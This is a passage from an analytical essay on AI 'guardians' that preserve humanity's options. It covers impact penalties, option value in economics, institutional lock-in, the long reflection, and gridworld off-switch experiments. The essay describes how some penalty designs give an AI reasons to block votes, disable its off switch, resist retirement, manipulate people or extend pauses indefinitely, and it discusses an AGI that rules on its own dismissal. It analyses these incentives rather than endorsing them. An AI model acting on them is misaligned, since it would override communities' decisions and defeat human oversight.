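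With equal weights, the size of the loss turns out to have little to do with the size of the decision. Suppose a world consists of many independent features, each of which can still take any of its values, and somebody permanently fixes one feature that had m possible values. Every state of the world with a different value for that feature is now out of reach. Without discounting, the share of states lost is therefore

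1 − 1/m

however many other features there are. A meal that someone can eat or leave has two values, so eating it loses half of all the states of the world. One community's library loses three quarters of them, even if the world contains a thousand other communities with reserves of their own. When a second community builds a library, the total rises to 15/16, and a third takes it to 63/64. The first library has used up most of the scale. A war that later destroyed every other reserve on Earth could add no more than 1/4 to the score, so any threshold low enough to catch the war would be low enough to catch somebody's lunch.

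A designer can avoid this by scoring each community separately and adding up the results. Suppose a thousand communities all have the learned weights. One library still scores 0.6 and one fire still scores 1. The communities agree by treaty that each will spend its reserve on a library. The treaty is a single decision that scores 600, so a guardian with a threshold of 0.8 blocks it. Raising the threshold above 600 would let the treaty through, but the guardian would then ignore a fire that destroyed six hundred reserves.

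If the same communities had built their libraries one at a time without consulting each other, each decision would have scored 0.6 and the guardian would have allowed them all, even though the total loss would have been the same. The threshold therefore penalizes joint decisions. Treaties, constitutions and new energy supply systems are the decisions most likely to exceed it, and they are also the ones people usually deliberate over most carefully. But a government preparing for war could divide its preparations into steps that each fell below the threshold.

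One informal proposal draws the line in much this way. It would have an advanced AI tolerate bad local decisions and intervene only when people threaten to close off possibilities for the whole system. The proposal rests on an argument about what a rational agent would do under uncertainty, with no formal model or experiment, and it acknowledges that the lack of any way to measure future possibilities could be fatal to it. It is useful here mainly for stating openly that people deserve protection because they produce new possibilities, and only for as long as they produce more than they destroy. An AI built on that principle would reconsider whether to protect humanity just when humanity was making its largest decision.

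### What the penalties were for

Researchers who work on impact penalties could fairly object that nobody proposed them as a goal for a guardian. *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes such penalties as a way to help prevent an AI from taking catastrophic actions, and suggests that some critics fault them for not doing things they were never meant to do. Krakovna and colleagues likewise did not claim to have a complete solution even for ordinary side effects. The objection is correct, so the arguments above count against the mandate but not against the penalties. The mandate's failure still matters because a builder might easily take a formula that works as a limit and use it as a goal.

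The objection also suggests a better design: give the guardian a list of dangers to deal with as its task, and keep the penalty as a penalty. Suppose the guardian gets a reward of 100 for putting out a fire and has an absolute penalty with the inaction baseline and a weight of 1. Saving the reserve from lightning incurs a total penalty of 75, so the guardian gains 25. Freezing the account to stop the library also incurs 75 but brings no reward, so the guardian doesn't do it. None of the four earlier scoring rules produced this combination of results.

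The guardian acts against fires because the designer has listed them as bad. It would do nothing about a flood, which is not on the list, so the designer must again anticipate every danger. A broad entry such as "war" or "collapse of government" would cover more dangers, but it leaves the guardian to judge which human decisions qualify. Even a narrow entry can lead the guardian to restrict what people do. If builders with blowtorches made a fire more likely, a guardian rewarded enough for preventing fires would have a reason to keep them out.

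### A penalty on becoming a guardian

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner proposed in 2018, is a more fundamental reply because it penalizes gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. Turner saw two ways an action can change an agent's abilities. It can commit resources to one goal, making them unavailable for others, or it can acquire resources and skills that help with nearly every goal. Worldwide surveillance and an army of robots would help with nearly every goal, so an agent that set out to obtain them would raise its attainable utility under almost any auxiliary reward function and be penalized for every increase.

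An example from Turner's 2018 work shows how the penalty is supposed to restrain such an agent. An agent stands in a row of three squares and can earn at most 1 for its main goal. Three auxiliary functions each give 1 for being in a particular square. The agent assigns a 95% chance to a person being about to switch it off, after which it could earn nothing under any of them. If it disables the switch, it can earn 1 under all three, so the average change is 0.95. To get the penalty, Turner divides this change by the product of a budget set by the designer and the impact of a trivial reference action, such as making one paperclip. With a budget of 1 and an impact of 0.5, the penalty is 1.9. No plan can earn more than 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

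If the method scales up, an agent of this kind would not turn itself into a guardian, however useful that would be for its task. This is a good answer to the fear that ordinary systems might gradually become guardians, but the method is less effective against a guardian that people install on purpose. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing from the present moment, so a guardian that already controls the surveillance network incurs no penalty for continuing to control it.

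It would be penalized for giving that control up. In the same example, the agent incurs a penalty of only 0.1 for shutting itself down when people were 95% likely to do it anyway. If the chance were 0.1%, the same calculation would give a penalty of about 2, which is more than the agent could earn. If nobody expected to remove an established guardian, it would therefore have a strong reason not to retire, and the handover that Goertzel planned for his Nanny within 200 years would count as an enormous impact. People could still switch such a guardian off themselves if they could reach the switch, because once it expects to be shut down, the penalty again discourages it from resisting.

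The penalty also does little to discourage persuasion. Turner acknowledged that his agents might still manipulate people if doing so gained the agents no power. He later expected the method to work poorly for effects far from the agent, such as those on the other side of the world, because they may not change what the agent itself can do.

The hardest choice is how large to make the budget. Turner recommended starting with a very small one and raising it gradually until the agent became useful. An agent allowed only as much impact as making a few paperclips can't stop a war, which requires influence over armies, money and communications. A budget large enough for that would also let a guardian stop a referendum.

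## Spending resources: when keeping an option stops being worth it

The mildest thing a guardian could do with that much influence is postpone a decision, and economists have a good argument for postponing some irreversible ones. People who will soon learn something that bears on a choice they can't take back may do better to wait, even if waiting has drawbacks. The reasoning differs from the similar-sounding case for penalizing lost options. Economists value an open option for what people may later do with it, so its value can shrink to nothing, whereas reachability depends only on whether the option is open.

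### Waiting for news about the dam

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could develop but not restore. Nobody knows how much later generations will value it. People who preserve the land can still develop it if they find that few care about it, but once it is developed they can't get it back, even if they learn that it was precious. Preservation is therefore worth more than its expected benefit, because it lets people act on what they learn. Economists call this extra worth quasi-option value, or simply option value.

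Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often. This holds even for planners who don't mind risk, so the value of waiting doesn't come only from an aversion to risk.

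The reserve can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the library would be worth 10 to the community. The dam would be worth either 16 or 0, with equal chances, and a study of the river will show which by next year. If the community has to choose today, it compares 10 for the library with an average of 8 for the dam and builds the library. If it waits, it builds the dam after a favourable study and the library after an unfavourable one, for an average of 13. That benefit comes a year late, so the community multiplies it by δ, its discount factor for one year. Waiting is better if

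13δ > 10

which means that δ must be greater than about 0.77. A community that values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's gets 12.35 by waiting. The argument depends on the library being irreversible. If the community could sell it next year for the full price, it could build at once and still switch to the dam later.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that investors should go ahead with a project only when they would lose more by waiting than the expected value of the information they would gain. Deferring the library loses 10(1 − δ). The study is worth 3δ because it raises the average outcome from 10 to 13. These amounts are equal when δ is about 0.77, the same threshold as before.

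Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished the option value of preservation from the value of information to the decision as a whole. In the library example, when δ is 0.95, the study raises the value of waiting by 2.85, from 9.5 to 12.35. But 0.5 of that gain only offsets the loss from getting the library a year late, so the study leaves the community 2.35 better off.

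The real-options view of investment applies the same reasoning to firms by treating an opportunity to invest like a financial option, which its holder can exercise now or keep for later. Dixit and Pindyck built a general theory of firms' investment decisions on this idea in *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that invests gives up the chance to wait for more information, and *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005) counts that loss as a cost of investing. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) points out that the usual rule, to invest whenever benefits exceed costs, omits this cost.

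If the community ignored the coming study, it would spend its reserve on any library worth more than 8, the dam's average value. If the community takes the study into account and δ is 0.95, it should build today only if the library is worth more than about 14.5.

Arrow and Fisher's result holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices like this one. When people can spend any part of a resource, the prospect of learning more does not always favour spending less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. For example, a hungry community may be right to eat its grain now even if it will know more about the harvest next year.

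### Once the news has come

After the study, the community knows what the dam is worth and would learn nothing by waiting another year. The table compares the two measures before and after the study, with δ = 0.95. The last column uses the earlier four-state model.

| Situation | Value of building the better project now | Value of waiting one more year | Share of states reachable if built / if kept |
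|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 10 | 12.35 | 1/4 / 1 |
| The dam turns out to be worth 16 | 16 | 15.2 | 1/4 / 1 |
| The dam turns out to be worth 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 1/4 / 1 |

The economic comparison reverses when the study arrives, but the reachability score doesn't change, so a guardian that maximises reachability keeps the reserve in all three rows. In the first year this happens to match the economic comparison, but the guardian would have kept the reserve even if no study had been coming.

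The measure also has no term for using an option. In a world without chance events or discounting, no action can raise the score, because a guardian that can get from Kept to Library can also get from Kept to any state it could reach from Library. Spending can only reduce the number of reachable states or leave it unchanged, so the guardian can only try to prevent losses. Learned weights don't change this, since Kept still scores higher than Library.

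For an ordinary agent, the task reward supplies the missing term, as it did for the omelette. A designer could likewise reward the guardian for the value of whatever the community builds, minus β times the reachability penalty. With yearly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, that penalty totals 75 before weighting. If β is above about 0.21, the guardian never allows even a dam worth 16. Between about 0.13 and 0.21, it allows the dam after a favourable study but keeps the money forever after an unfavourable one. Below about 0.13, it correctly waits for the study and then allows the better project.

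But an agent that plans ahead with the right values would wait for useful information even with β at zero, because waiting leads to better results. Adding a penalty for lost options double-counts part of that benefit. Designers added these penalties because they worried about agents with the wrong reward function. That worry justifies caution while people are unsure what they want, but not a penalty that stays the same after they have found out.

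### Options that lapse by themselves

So far the reserve has kept its value while unused, but many resources don't. Suppose someone has food that will rot in ten days, and the model has four states: Fresh, Eaten, Given Away and Rotten. All four are reachable from Fresh, and the other three are permanent. Eating the food tonight therefore makes 3/4 of the states unreachable, and letting it rot does the same ten days later. With one step per day, a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty weight of 1, a guardian would give up as much as 7.2 to stop the owner from eating the food until the last day. After that, it would be indifferent between the food being eaten and being left to rot.

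Learned weights would help on the last day, because a guardian that had learned to give Rotten no weight would favor someone eating or taking the food. Until then, it would still favor leaving the food uneaten. It would favor freezing the food even more, since frozen food keeps every option open until someone thaws it.

Some options also last only as long as a person lives. Suppose the founder of the community has always wanted a library and will die next year. The model has four states, defined by whether she is alive and whether the money has become a library. If the community builds now, two states are reachable this year and one next year. If it keeps the money, all four are reachable this year and two next year. Keeping the money scores higher in both years, although the founder then never sees the library. The score counts that outcome as available until she dies but adds nothing for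 bringing it about.

The economists' calculation can include her death as a loss from waiting, since the community would still have its money next year but would have lost the most valuable use of a library. Suppose the library would be worth only 4 without her. Waiting for the study then yields 0.95 × (16 + 4)/2, or 9.5, while building now yields 10, so the community should build now.

### Delay on a cosmic scale

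Energy is the largest resource that disperses while nobody uses it. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by not yet using the energy of other stars. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. Computers running on one star's energy might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, and simulating a human mind might take 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. On those figures, humanity loses about 10<sup>29</sup> possible lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. With 10 billion biological humans around each star instead, the loss would still be more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives per second.

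Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care much more about safety than about speed, even though these numbers seem to favour spending as quickly as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today can probably change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Reducing the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

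The conclusion changes for someone who cares mainly about people who already exist or will exist anyway. Some people alive today might live to benefit from technology if it advanced quickly, but could die of old age during a long delay. Bostrom thought this view requires weighing the risk of catastrophe against the deaths that occur during the delay. How bad a year's delay would be therefore depends on a disputed ethical question, which a guardian would have to settle before deciding whether to wait.

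In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated how quickly distant resources move out of reach. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so even light sent today can never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything inside this limit the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives about the same limit and reports that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field image already lie beyond it.

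About three galaxies leave the affectable universe each year. This is an enormous loss in absolute terms, but only about one part in 5 billion of what remains. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20%. Ord argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the ships, the chance of success or the quality of what people eventually build by even one part in 5 billion. Because so little is lost by waiting, it is also easier to justify a long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity would think carefully before making its largest irreversible decisions.

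These figures assume that the density of dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. Ord notes that if the density increased, the universe could tear itself apart and people would have much less time. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit on the number of galaxies people could reach.

A reachability score would penalize the same delay much more heavily. Suppose the model allows two possible futures for each galaxy. Each galaxy that moves out of reach then halves the number of reachable states, as a meal did in the earlier example, so the first year's three losses would remove seven-eighths of the score. A guardian using this score would have reason to launch ships immediately, at almost any risk, and then prevent the settlers from using much of what they found. Scoring each galaxy separately and adding up the results would bring the yearly loss back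 to roughly Ord's figure, but the guardian would still have reason to stop the settlers from using those resources.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

Sometimes a resource becomes more useful with time, which gives people a reason to save it even if they have nothing left to learn. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that this could explain why we see no aliens. Advanced civilizations might gather resources and then aestivate, or sleep through a warm period, until the universe is colder.

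The argument begins with Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. Even very efficient computers must erase some bits, for example to correct errors. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as the universe expands. After about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees. The same amount of energy could then erase up to 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits, though Sandberg and colleagues expected the practical gain to be smaller.

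The floor also means that waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. Without it, it might always be better to wait a little longer, and nobody would ever use the energy. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". A guardian that maximises reachability would also postpone spending forever, because its score never gives it a reason to start.

How much a civilization loses by waiting depends partly on which resources it can use. Bostrom counted the light of unused suns as waste. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that a typical star loses only about 0.07% of its mass through the energy it emits, so a civilization that could convert the rest of the mass into energy would lose little by leaving the stars burning. A civilization that could use only starlight would have little left by the time the universe was cold.

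A very small risk could also make the wait not worthwhile. An annual chance of about one in 20 billion that a civilization would lose its stored energy would cancel a gain of 10<sup>30</sup> over 1.4 trillion years. Discounting future benefits at the same rate would have the same effect. Sandberg and colleagues argue that mature civilizations would have very low discount rates, and that people who slept through the wait would experience no delay. They also assume that these civilizations can coordinate their members, some of whom would probably want to use energy sooner. They note that a civilization could prevent its members from behaving in certain ways. A plan to save energy for a trillion years might therefore need something like a guardian to enforce it.

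Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a flaw in the physical argument. Landauer's limit depends on the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat, but a computer doesn't have to release its heat into the background radiation. The universe is full of matter that has not reached equilibrium, such as pairs of objects at different temperatures. This matter can absorb disorder, and using up one bit of its order allows a computer to erase one bit of error, whether now or later. A civilization therefore loses nothing by using these resources now, provided it doesn't release heat into the background.

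According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilization could gain by waiting for the background to cool only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature. If that matter is ten times as hot as the background, and the background later cools to a thousandth of its present temperature, their formula gives a civilization that waits about 1,500 times as many erasures as one that uses the temperature difference immediately. Even then, they suggest, the civilization could enclose some of the radiation in a container and use that as a further resource.

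If Sandberg and colleagues were right, a guardian that let people use energy now could destroy nearly all of its potential value. If Bennett and colleagues are right, as their more explicit model suggests, a guardian that stopped people from using it could deprive them of energy for a trillion years with no benefit. A guardian could make either mistake while trying to preserve the value of humanity's options. Reachability doesn't help the guardian choose, because it doesn't measure how much anyone could do with the energy at different times.

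### What each guardian would need to know

A reachability guardian would resist the library, the dam and the family dinner, because each makes some states permanently unreachable. It would allow fully reversible spending, such as a loan the borrower is certain to repay. To apply its rule, it would need a list of possible states and a way to predict which states lead to which others. It wouldn't need to know why anyone wanted a library, whether a study was coming or who would die before the money ran out.

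An option-value guardian would delay the library until the study was finished, then let the community build the better project. It would not delay dinner unless the benefits of waiting outweighed the drawbacks of a late meal. To decide, it would need to know how valuable each use was, how likely each result of the study was, when the study would finish, and what the community would lose in the meantime.

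If the guardian is wrong about when information will arrive, its delays could become a permanent ban. Suppose the study has a fixed chance of finishing each year instead of a definite date. With δ at 0.95, waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 18%, an average wait of less than six years. A guardian that estimates the chance at 50% will wait. If the study never finishes and the guardian doesn't revise its estimate, it will make the same calculation every year and never let the builders start.

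Better forecasts wouldn't settle every dispute, either. Suppose many people in the community are old, and the community values next year's benefits at only 70% of this year's. Waiting for the study is then worth 9.1 to them, so they vote to build the library now. A guardian that uses a discount factor of 0.95 would delay the work for a year. The guardian knows nothing about the river that the community doesn't, and the study can't determine how patient the community ought to be.

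## Transforming institutions: rules that close some options and open others

Spending a reserve doesn't change how a community makes its next decision, but changing its institutions alters who decides, by what procedure, and which of its promises other people will believe. A binding rule therefore removes some futures and makes others possible. Whether the rule raises or lowers a guardian's score depends on which of those futures the model includes.

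### One constitution, three scores

Suppose the community's elected assembly can seize anyone's property. Neighbouring towns would lend the community money for a bridge, a hospital or a school, but only if they were sure of being repaid. Someone drafts a constitution that forbids seizures and that nobody can repeal. The community will vote on it once, and the lenders will leave if the constitution is rejected.

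A guardian told to preserve options compares the two possible results by the share of states it could still reach after each, without discounting. The shortest list of states has five: Undecided, Rejected, Adopted, Farms Seized and Savings Seized. A longer list adds the three things a loan could pay for. The longest also splits each seizure into two states, depending on whether the property goes to the treasury or to the assembly's friends. In this example, the community can make only one seizure or take only one loan, and each is permanent.

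| States in the model | Reachable after rejection | Reachable after adoption | Adoption minus rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote and two seizures | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | −0.4 |
| The same, plus bridge, hospital and school | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | +0.125 |
| The same, with each seizure split in two | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −0.1 |

With a penalty weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the guardian would give up as much as 40 to defeat the constitution if it used the shortest list. With the loans added to the list, it would give up as much as 12.5 to get the constitution passed, and with the longest list it would give up as much as 10 to defeat it again. Only the list differs between the three cases. In every case the guardian would do better still by preventing the vote, because before the vote it can steer towards either result and every state remains reachable.

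Learned weights would help with the seizures, since few people want them. But a weight can't apply to a bridge that isn't on the list of options, and to include it the modeller would have to know how lenders respond to constitutions.

The published penalties don't let gained options offset lost ones. With the eight-state list, truncated relative reachability penalises adoption by 3/8 if the baseline is Rejected, and rejection by 1/2 if the baseline is Adopted. An agent with this penalty therefore has a reason to favour whichever result it predicted.

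Someone has to choose the list, because nobody can calculate the measure over every state of a real society. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that a practical version might use a set of representative states. Most reasonable samples will probably give the same answer for a room with a vase, but in the constitutional example, the choice of sample determines which side the guardian takes.

A constitution that people can repeal slowly reduces reachability far less than a permanent one. Suppose the assembly can repeal this one after giving ten years' notice. With yearly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the reachability of Rejected from Adopted is about 0.90 instead of 0, so the loss is about a tenth of the loss from permanence. The delay still provides most of the benefit of the binding rule, because anyone who lends for less than ten years is safe. If the assembly could repeal the rule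 overnight, reachability would hardly fall, but nobody would lend.

### Courts that strike down amendments

Some countries already have safeguards of this kind. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution since 1949, forbids parliament to amend away human dignity, democracy, the rule of law or the division of the country into states, however large the majority. The drafters had seen the Reichstag use a two-thirds majority in 1933 to hand its powers to Hitler's government.

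India's Supreme Court read such a clause into the constitution, whose text doesn't contain one. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the court held by seven votes to six that Parliament may amend any article but may not alter the constitution's basic structure. It left later judges to work out what the basic structure includes. In 1976, during a state of emergency, Parliament passed an amendment declaring that its amending power had no limits. The court struck this down in *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* (1980), reasoning that a body with a limited power can't use that power to remove the limits on it.

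A ban on abolishing elections protects the ability to revise everything else, because a country without elections may have no peaceful way to change course. Germany without its states could still hold elections and bring the states back later, so a ban on abolishing them protects a particular arrangement. A reachability guardian would treat abolishing elections and abolishing the states alike if each permanently fixed a feature that had two possible values.

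A case from 2015 is harder to classify. India's Parliament had voted almost unanimously for a constitutional amendment that let a commission including the law minister choose senior judges, replacing a system in which judges largely choose one another. Enough state legislatures had ratified it, but the Supreme Court struck it down, holding that judicial independence is part of the constitution's basic structure. The ruling arguably protected future choice, since a court filled with a government's friends might not stop that government from cancelling an election. But the judges were also ruling on their own power to select their colleagues.

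People can overrule both courts, though not easily. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt another constitution, and lawyers dispute whether that constitution would have to respect the same limits. In India, a larger bench could abandon the 1973 doctrine. Neither court has its own police, so its judgments work only if officials carry them out. The judges also change, because German constitutional judges serve a single twelve-year term and Indian Supreme Court judges retire at 65.

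### A constitution that a machine enforces

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a guardian without these limits. In its scenario, a single country or alliance dominates the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. The rulers train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it control of military and police machines, which watch for attempts to build disloyal ones. They store copies of the AGI in several places in case somebody destroys one, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions have kept its goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution.

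*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions of this sort could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It defines a feature of society as locked in at some moment if people were notably uncertain about its long-run form beforehand, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards.

MacAskill prefers this definition to the more obvious one, a condition that society can't escape. In some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change society but never will. Reachability misses these cases because a future counts as reachable even if the agent is certain never to choose it. An AGI that enforced one constitution forever could have enforced another, so by its own reachability score it would have closed off very little.

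A guardian that measured lock-in by probabilities would avoid this mistake, but it would still object to a constitution that people wanted, because constitutions are meant to make some futures very unlikely. MacAskill himself expects that two countries might both gain from a treaty enforced by AGI, since it could help them avoid a war.

He also describes how lock-in could defeat the test of consent, which seemed more promising than asking who caused a loss. Rulers who could design the next generation's preferences would not need to watch their citizens, because the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime. A guardian that allowed any change with majority support would allow this regime to continue. It could object only if it knew how people had acquired their opinions.

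### Thinking first

Some philosophers fear lock-in and propose that humanity postpone its largest irreversible steps. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent ruin to a low level, then enter a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then create it. The steps he would postpone include genetically improving human biology and letting people take on very different biological forms. Ord compares the first two stages to designing a constitution for humanity. He does not want a single world state, because he thinks it might lead to global totalitarianism or make bad values permanent. He guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone else.

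MacAskill argues from past moral mistakes. In interviews quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he pointed out that Aristotle thought carefully about ethics and still defended slavery, so people today are probably making errors of similar size. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years before anyone settled the stars. If civilisation lasts a billion years, that is 0.001% of its history. Without an agreement of this kind, a temporary advantage might decide the outcome. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country could seize the solar system's unclaimed resources, gain up to a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth, and outgrow all the others without fighting them.

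The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) that the plan would require far more control than its supporters admit. He says people's small choices tend to move together, and within a few decades they add up to changes that could be reversed only at enormous cost. A government could prevent nuclear wars and pandemics by controlling a few exceptional dangers. To prevent ordinary change from accumulating for centuries, it would have to be far stronger and more intrusive, and Hanson says such a power would deserve to be called a world government.

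He also doubts that the reflection would end. People who had lived for generations in an unchanging society might come to see it as ideal, and a rule requiring strong consensus would let a small group keep it going. If ending it required twenty regions to agree, and each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all twenty would agree only about 12% of the time.

Some replies in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of Hanson's post, try to reduce how much control the long reflection would need. One suggests allowing changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbidding only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Someone answered that, with enough money and coordination, people might be able to reverse anything short of extinction. The suggested rule would then forbid very little, far less than Hanson's standard, which would forbid most of the changes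 in history.

The reachability formula doesn't resolve the dispute. Without discounting, a change that takes 200 years to undo counts as no loss. With yearly steps, a discount factor of 0.999 puts the reachability of the old arrangement at about 0.82, and 0.99 puts it at about 0.13. The discount also accounts only for time. Krakovna and colleagues noted that their measure ignores what an agent would have to sacrifice along the way, so a country that could restore its old constitution in a year by fighting a civil war would count as having an easy way back.

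In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker questions the order of the stages. Reaching a safe and patient world might take a global government or something close to it, and setting one up is the kind of momentous decision that the reflection is supposed to come before. The entry *Long reflection* on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly concludes that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open conflict too often for humanity to finish one before starting the other. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that halting material progress could make people less able to reason and make moral progress, which was the purpose of the halt.

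Besides these drawbacks of a long reflection, its benefits may be missing where people would need them most. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* disputes one argument for humanity's survival, that later generations could choose extinction if the future turned out badly. The post argues that the worst futures are likely to be those in which the people or machines in charge are indifferent, malicious or no longer able to coordinate, and so wouldn't use that option.

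Suppose a large project will be worth either 10 or −10, with equal chances, and stopping it gives 0. If the people later in charge always stop a bad project, the option to stop raises the average outcome from 0 to 5. But if the project goes badly only when those people don't care about the harm, they never stop it, and the average stays at 0. A reachability guardian would record the option as open in both cases.

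The post does not argue against keeping options open in general, and it does not recommend extinction. Lukas Gloor, whom it quotes, accepts that option value still counts for something, since later generations will know more and may find considerations nobody has thought of yet. The objection is strongest against a guardian that counts options without considering who will hold them. An institution that makes its members more careful and more willing to listen could be worth more than many extra futures, even if it closes some of them.

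MacAskill has since moved in this direction. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) replaces a fixed long reflection with "viatopia", an intermediate society that is on course for a future close to the best available, whatever that turns out to be. Keeping many futures possible is only one feature on his provisional list. Others include helping people reflect on their values, arranging debate so that better arguments win, and making these structures hard to overturn. This last feature means protecting some institutions from revision, which raises the courts' problem on a larger scale. He adds that advanced AI might let the reflection take much less calendar time than he once supposed. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of such plans, replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most people lack the ability or the philosophical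 tradition to reflect on their values well.

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025), published the previous year, proposes starting with short steps rather than asking for centuries at the outset. The country that leads in AI would pause development for one month, and its leaders could then extend the pause if they needed more time. Similarly, a global convention could take a month to write a constitution that lasts only a year, after which its members would negotiate again. But the essay warns that rulers can entrench themselves in the same way. A government that is secure for ten years may use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then for forty more, reaching seventy years without anyone having planned it. One commenter thought the series of conventions also looked like this kind of gradual lock-in.

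A guardian could exploit renewable pauses as easily as it could renew a ten-step delay to the library. If a pause ends unless people vote to extend it, the guardian can prolong it only by persuading them. If the guardian decides whether to extend the pause, or can block the consensus needed to end it, it can prolong the pause indefinitely.

### Switching the guardian off

People might respond by voting to switch the guardian off or replace it. The closest experiment is Survival Incentive, a gridworld that Turner and colleagues designed. An agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, but an off switch ends the episode before the agent gets there unless it disables the switch. Krakovna and colleagues ran their agents in this world with two of the three baselines.

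| Measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Relative reachability, truncated | Left the switch alone | Disabled it |
| Relative reachability, absolute | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, truncated | Left the switch alone | Disabled it |
| Attainable utility, absolute | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |

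The inaction baseline is a world in which the agent has been idle and the episode has ended. Compared with that world, disabling the switch counts mainly as a gain, which truncated penalties ignore. Unreachability probably deterred the agent because, once the switch no longer works, the agent can't get back to the state in which it is off. Relative reachability counts this as the loss of only one state among many.

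The results are fragile even within gridworlds. Krakovna and colleagues report that the pattern did not hold in a second world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode. They had no results for the stepwise baseline, because their method of simulating inaction assumed a world without chance events. Turner and colleagues tested that baseline and found that the outcome depended on how far ahead the agent looked. An agent that compared disabling the switch now with waiting a single step disabled it, because it could still do so after the wait. When the comparison covered several steps of waiting, the agent left the switch alone. A community that voted to retire its guardian in ten years would therefore need the guardian's comparison to extend that far.

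Very little of this applies to a real institution. The gridworld has only about 19 states, and the switch stands for a decision that somebody has already made. Nobody campaigns for or against the shutdown, and no successor is waiting. The agent can't offer concessions, publish a warning about life without it or ask for another year. The experiment does show that changing the penalty formula can be enough to make an agent resist or accept being switched off. It provides no evidence about how a capable guardian would behave when people disagreed over whether to remove it.

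People would also have to agree on who had the authority to do so. In MacAskill's sketch of an enforced constitution, military and police machines refer disputed questions to the AGI. If citizens voted to replace it and their opponents called the vote invalid, the AGI would decide whether it had been dismissed. In 2015, five Indian judges were in a similar position when they ruled on how judges are appointed. All five had retired by the end of 2018, so other judges would hear a new challenge, whereas an AGI with stored copies could keep hearing every challenge itself.

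## Designs that leave irreversible choices to people

A machine that rules on every challenge to its own authority makes the final decision on every irreversible choice. Several designs try to leave that decision to people, either by changing what the system scores or by limiting what it may do about a loss. In the reserve example, a design passes if the guardian lets the community build the library it voted for and still puts out a fire started by lightning. A fire that someone starts on purpose is a harder case.

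### Scoring what other people can get

The penalties described so far measure what the agent itself could reach or attain. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, gave the agent a stake in what happens to everyone else instead. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, its reward for the last step becomes

α<sub>1</sub> · r<sub>1</sub> + γ · α<sub>2</sub> · Σ<sub>V</sub> P(V) · V(s′)

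Here r<sub>1</sub> is the reward for the agent's own task. Each V is one guess at how much reward others will collect from s′ onward, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficients" α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> weight the agent's own reward and other people's reward. A second version adds other people's reward at every step, which suits a guardian better because a guardian never finishes its task.

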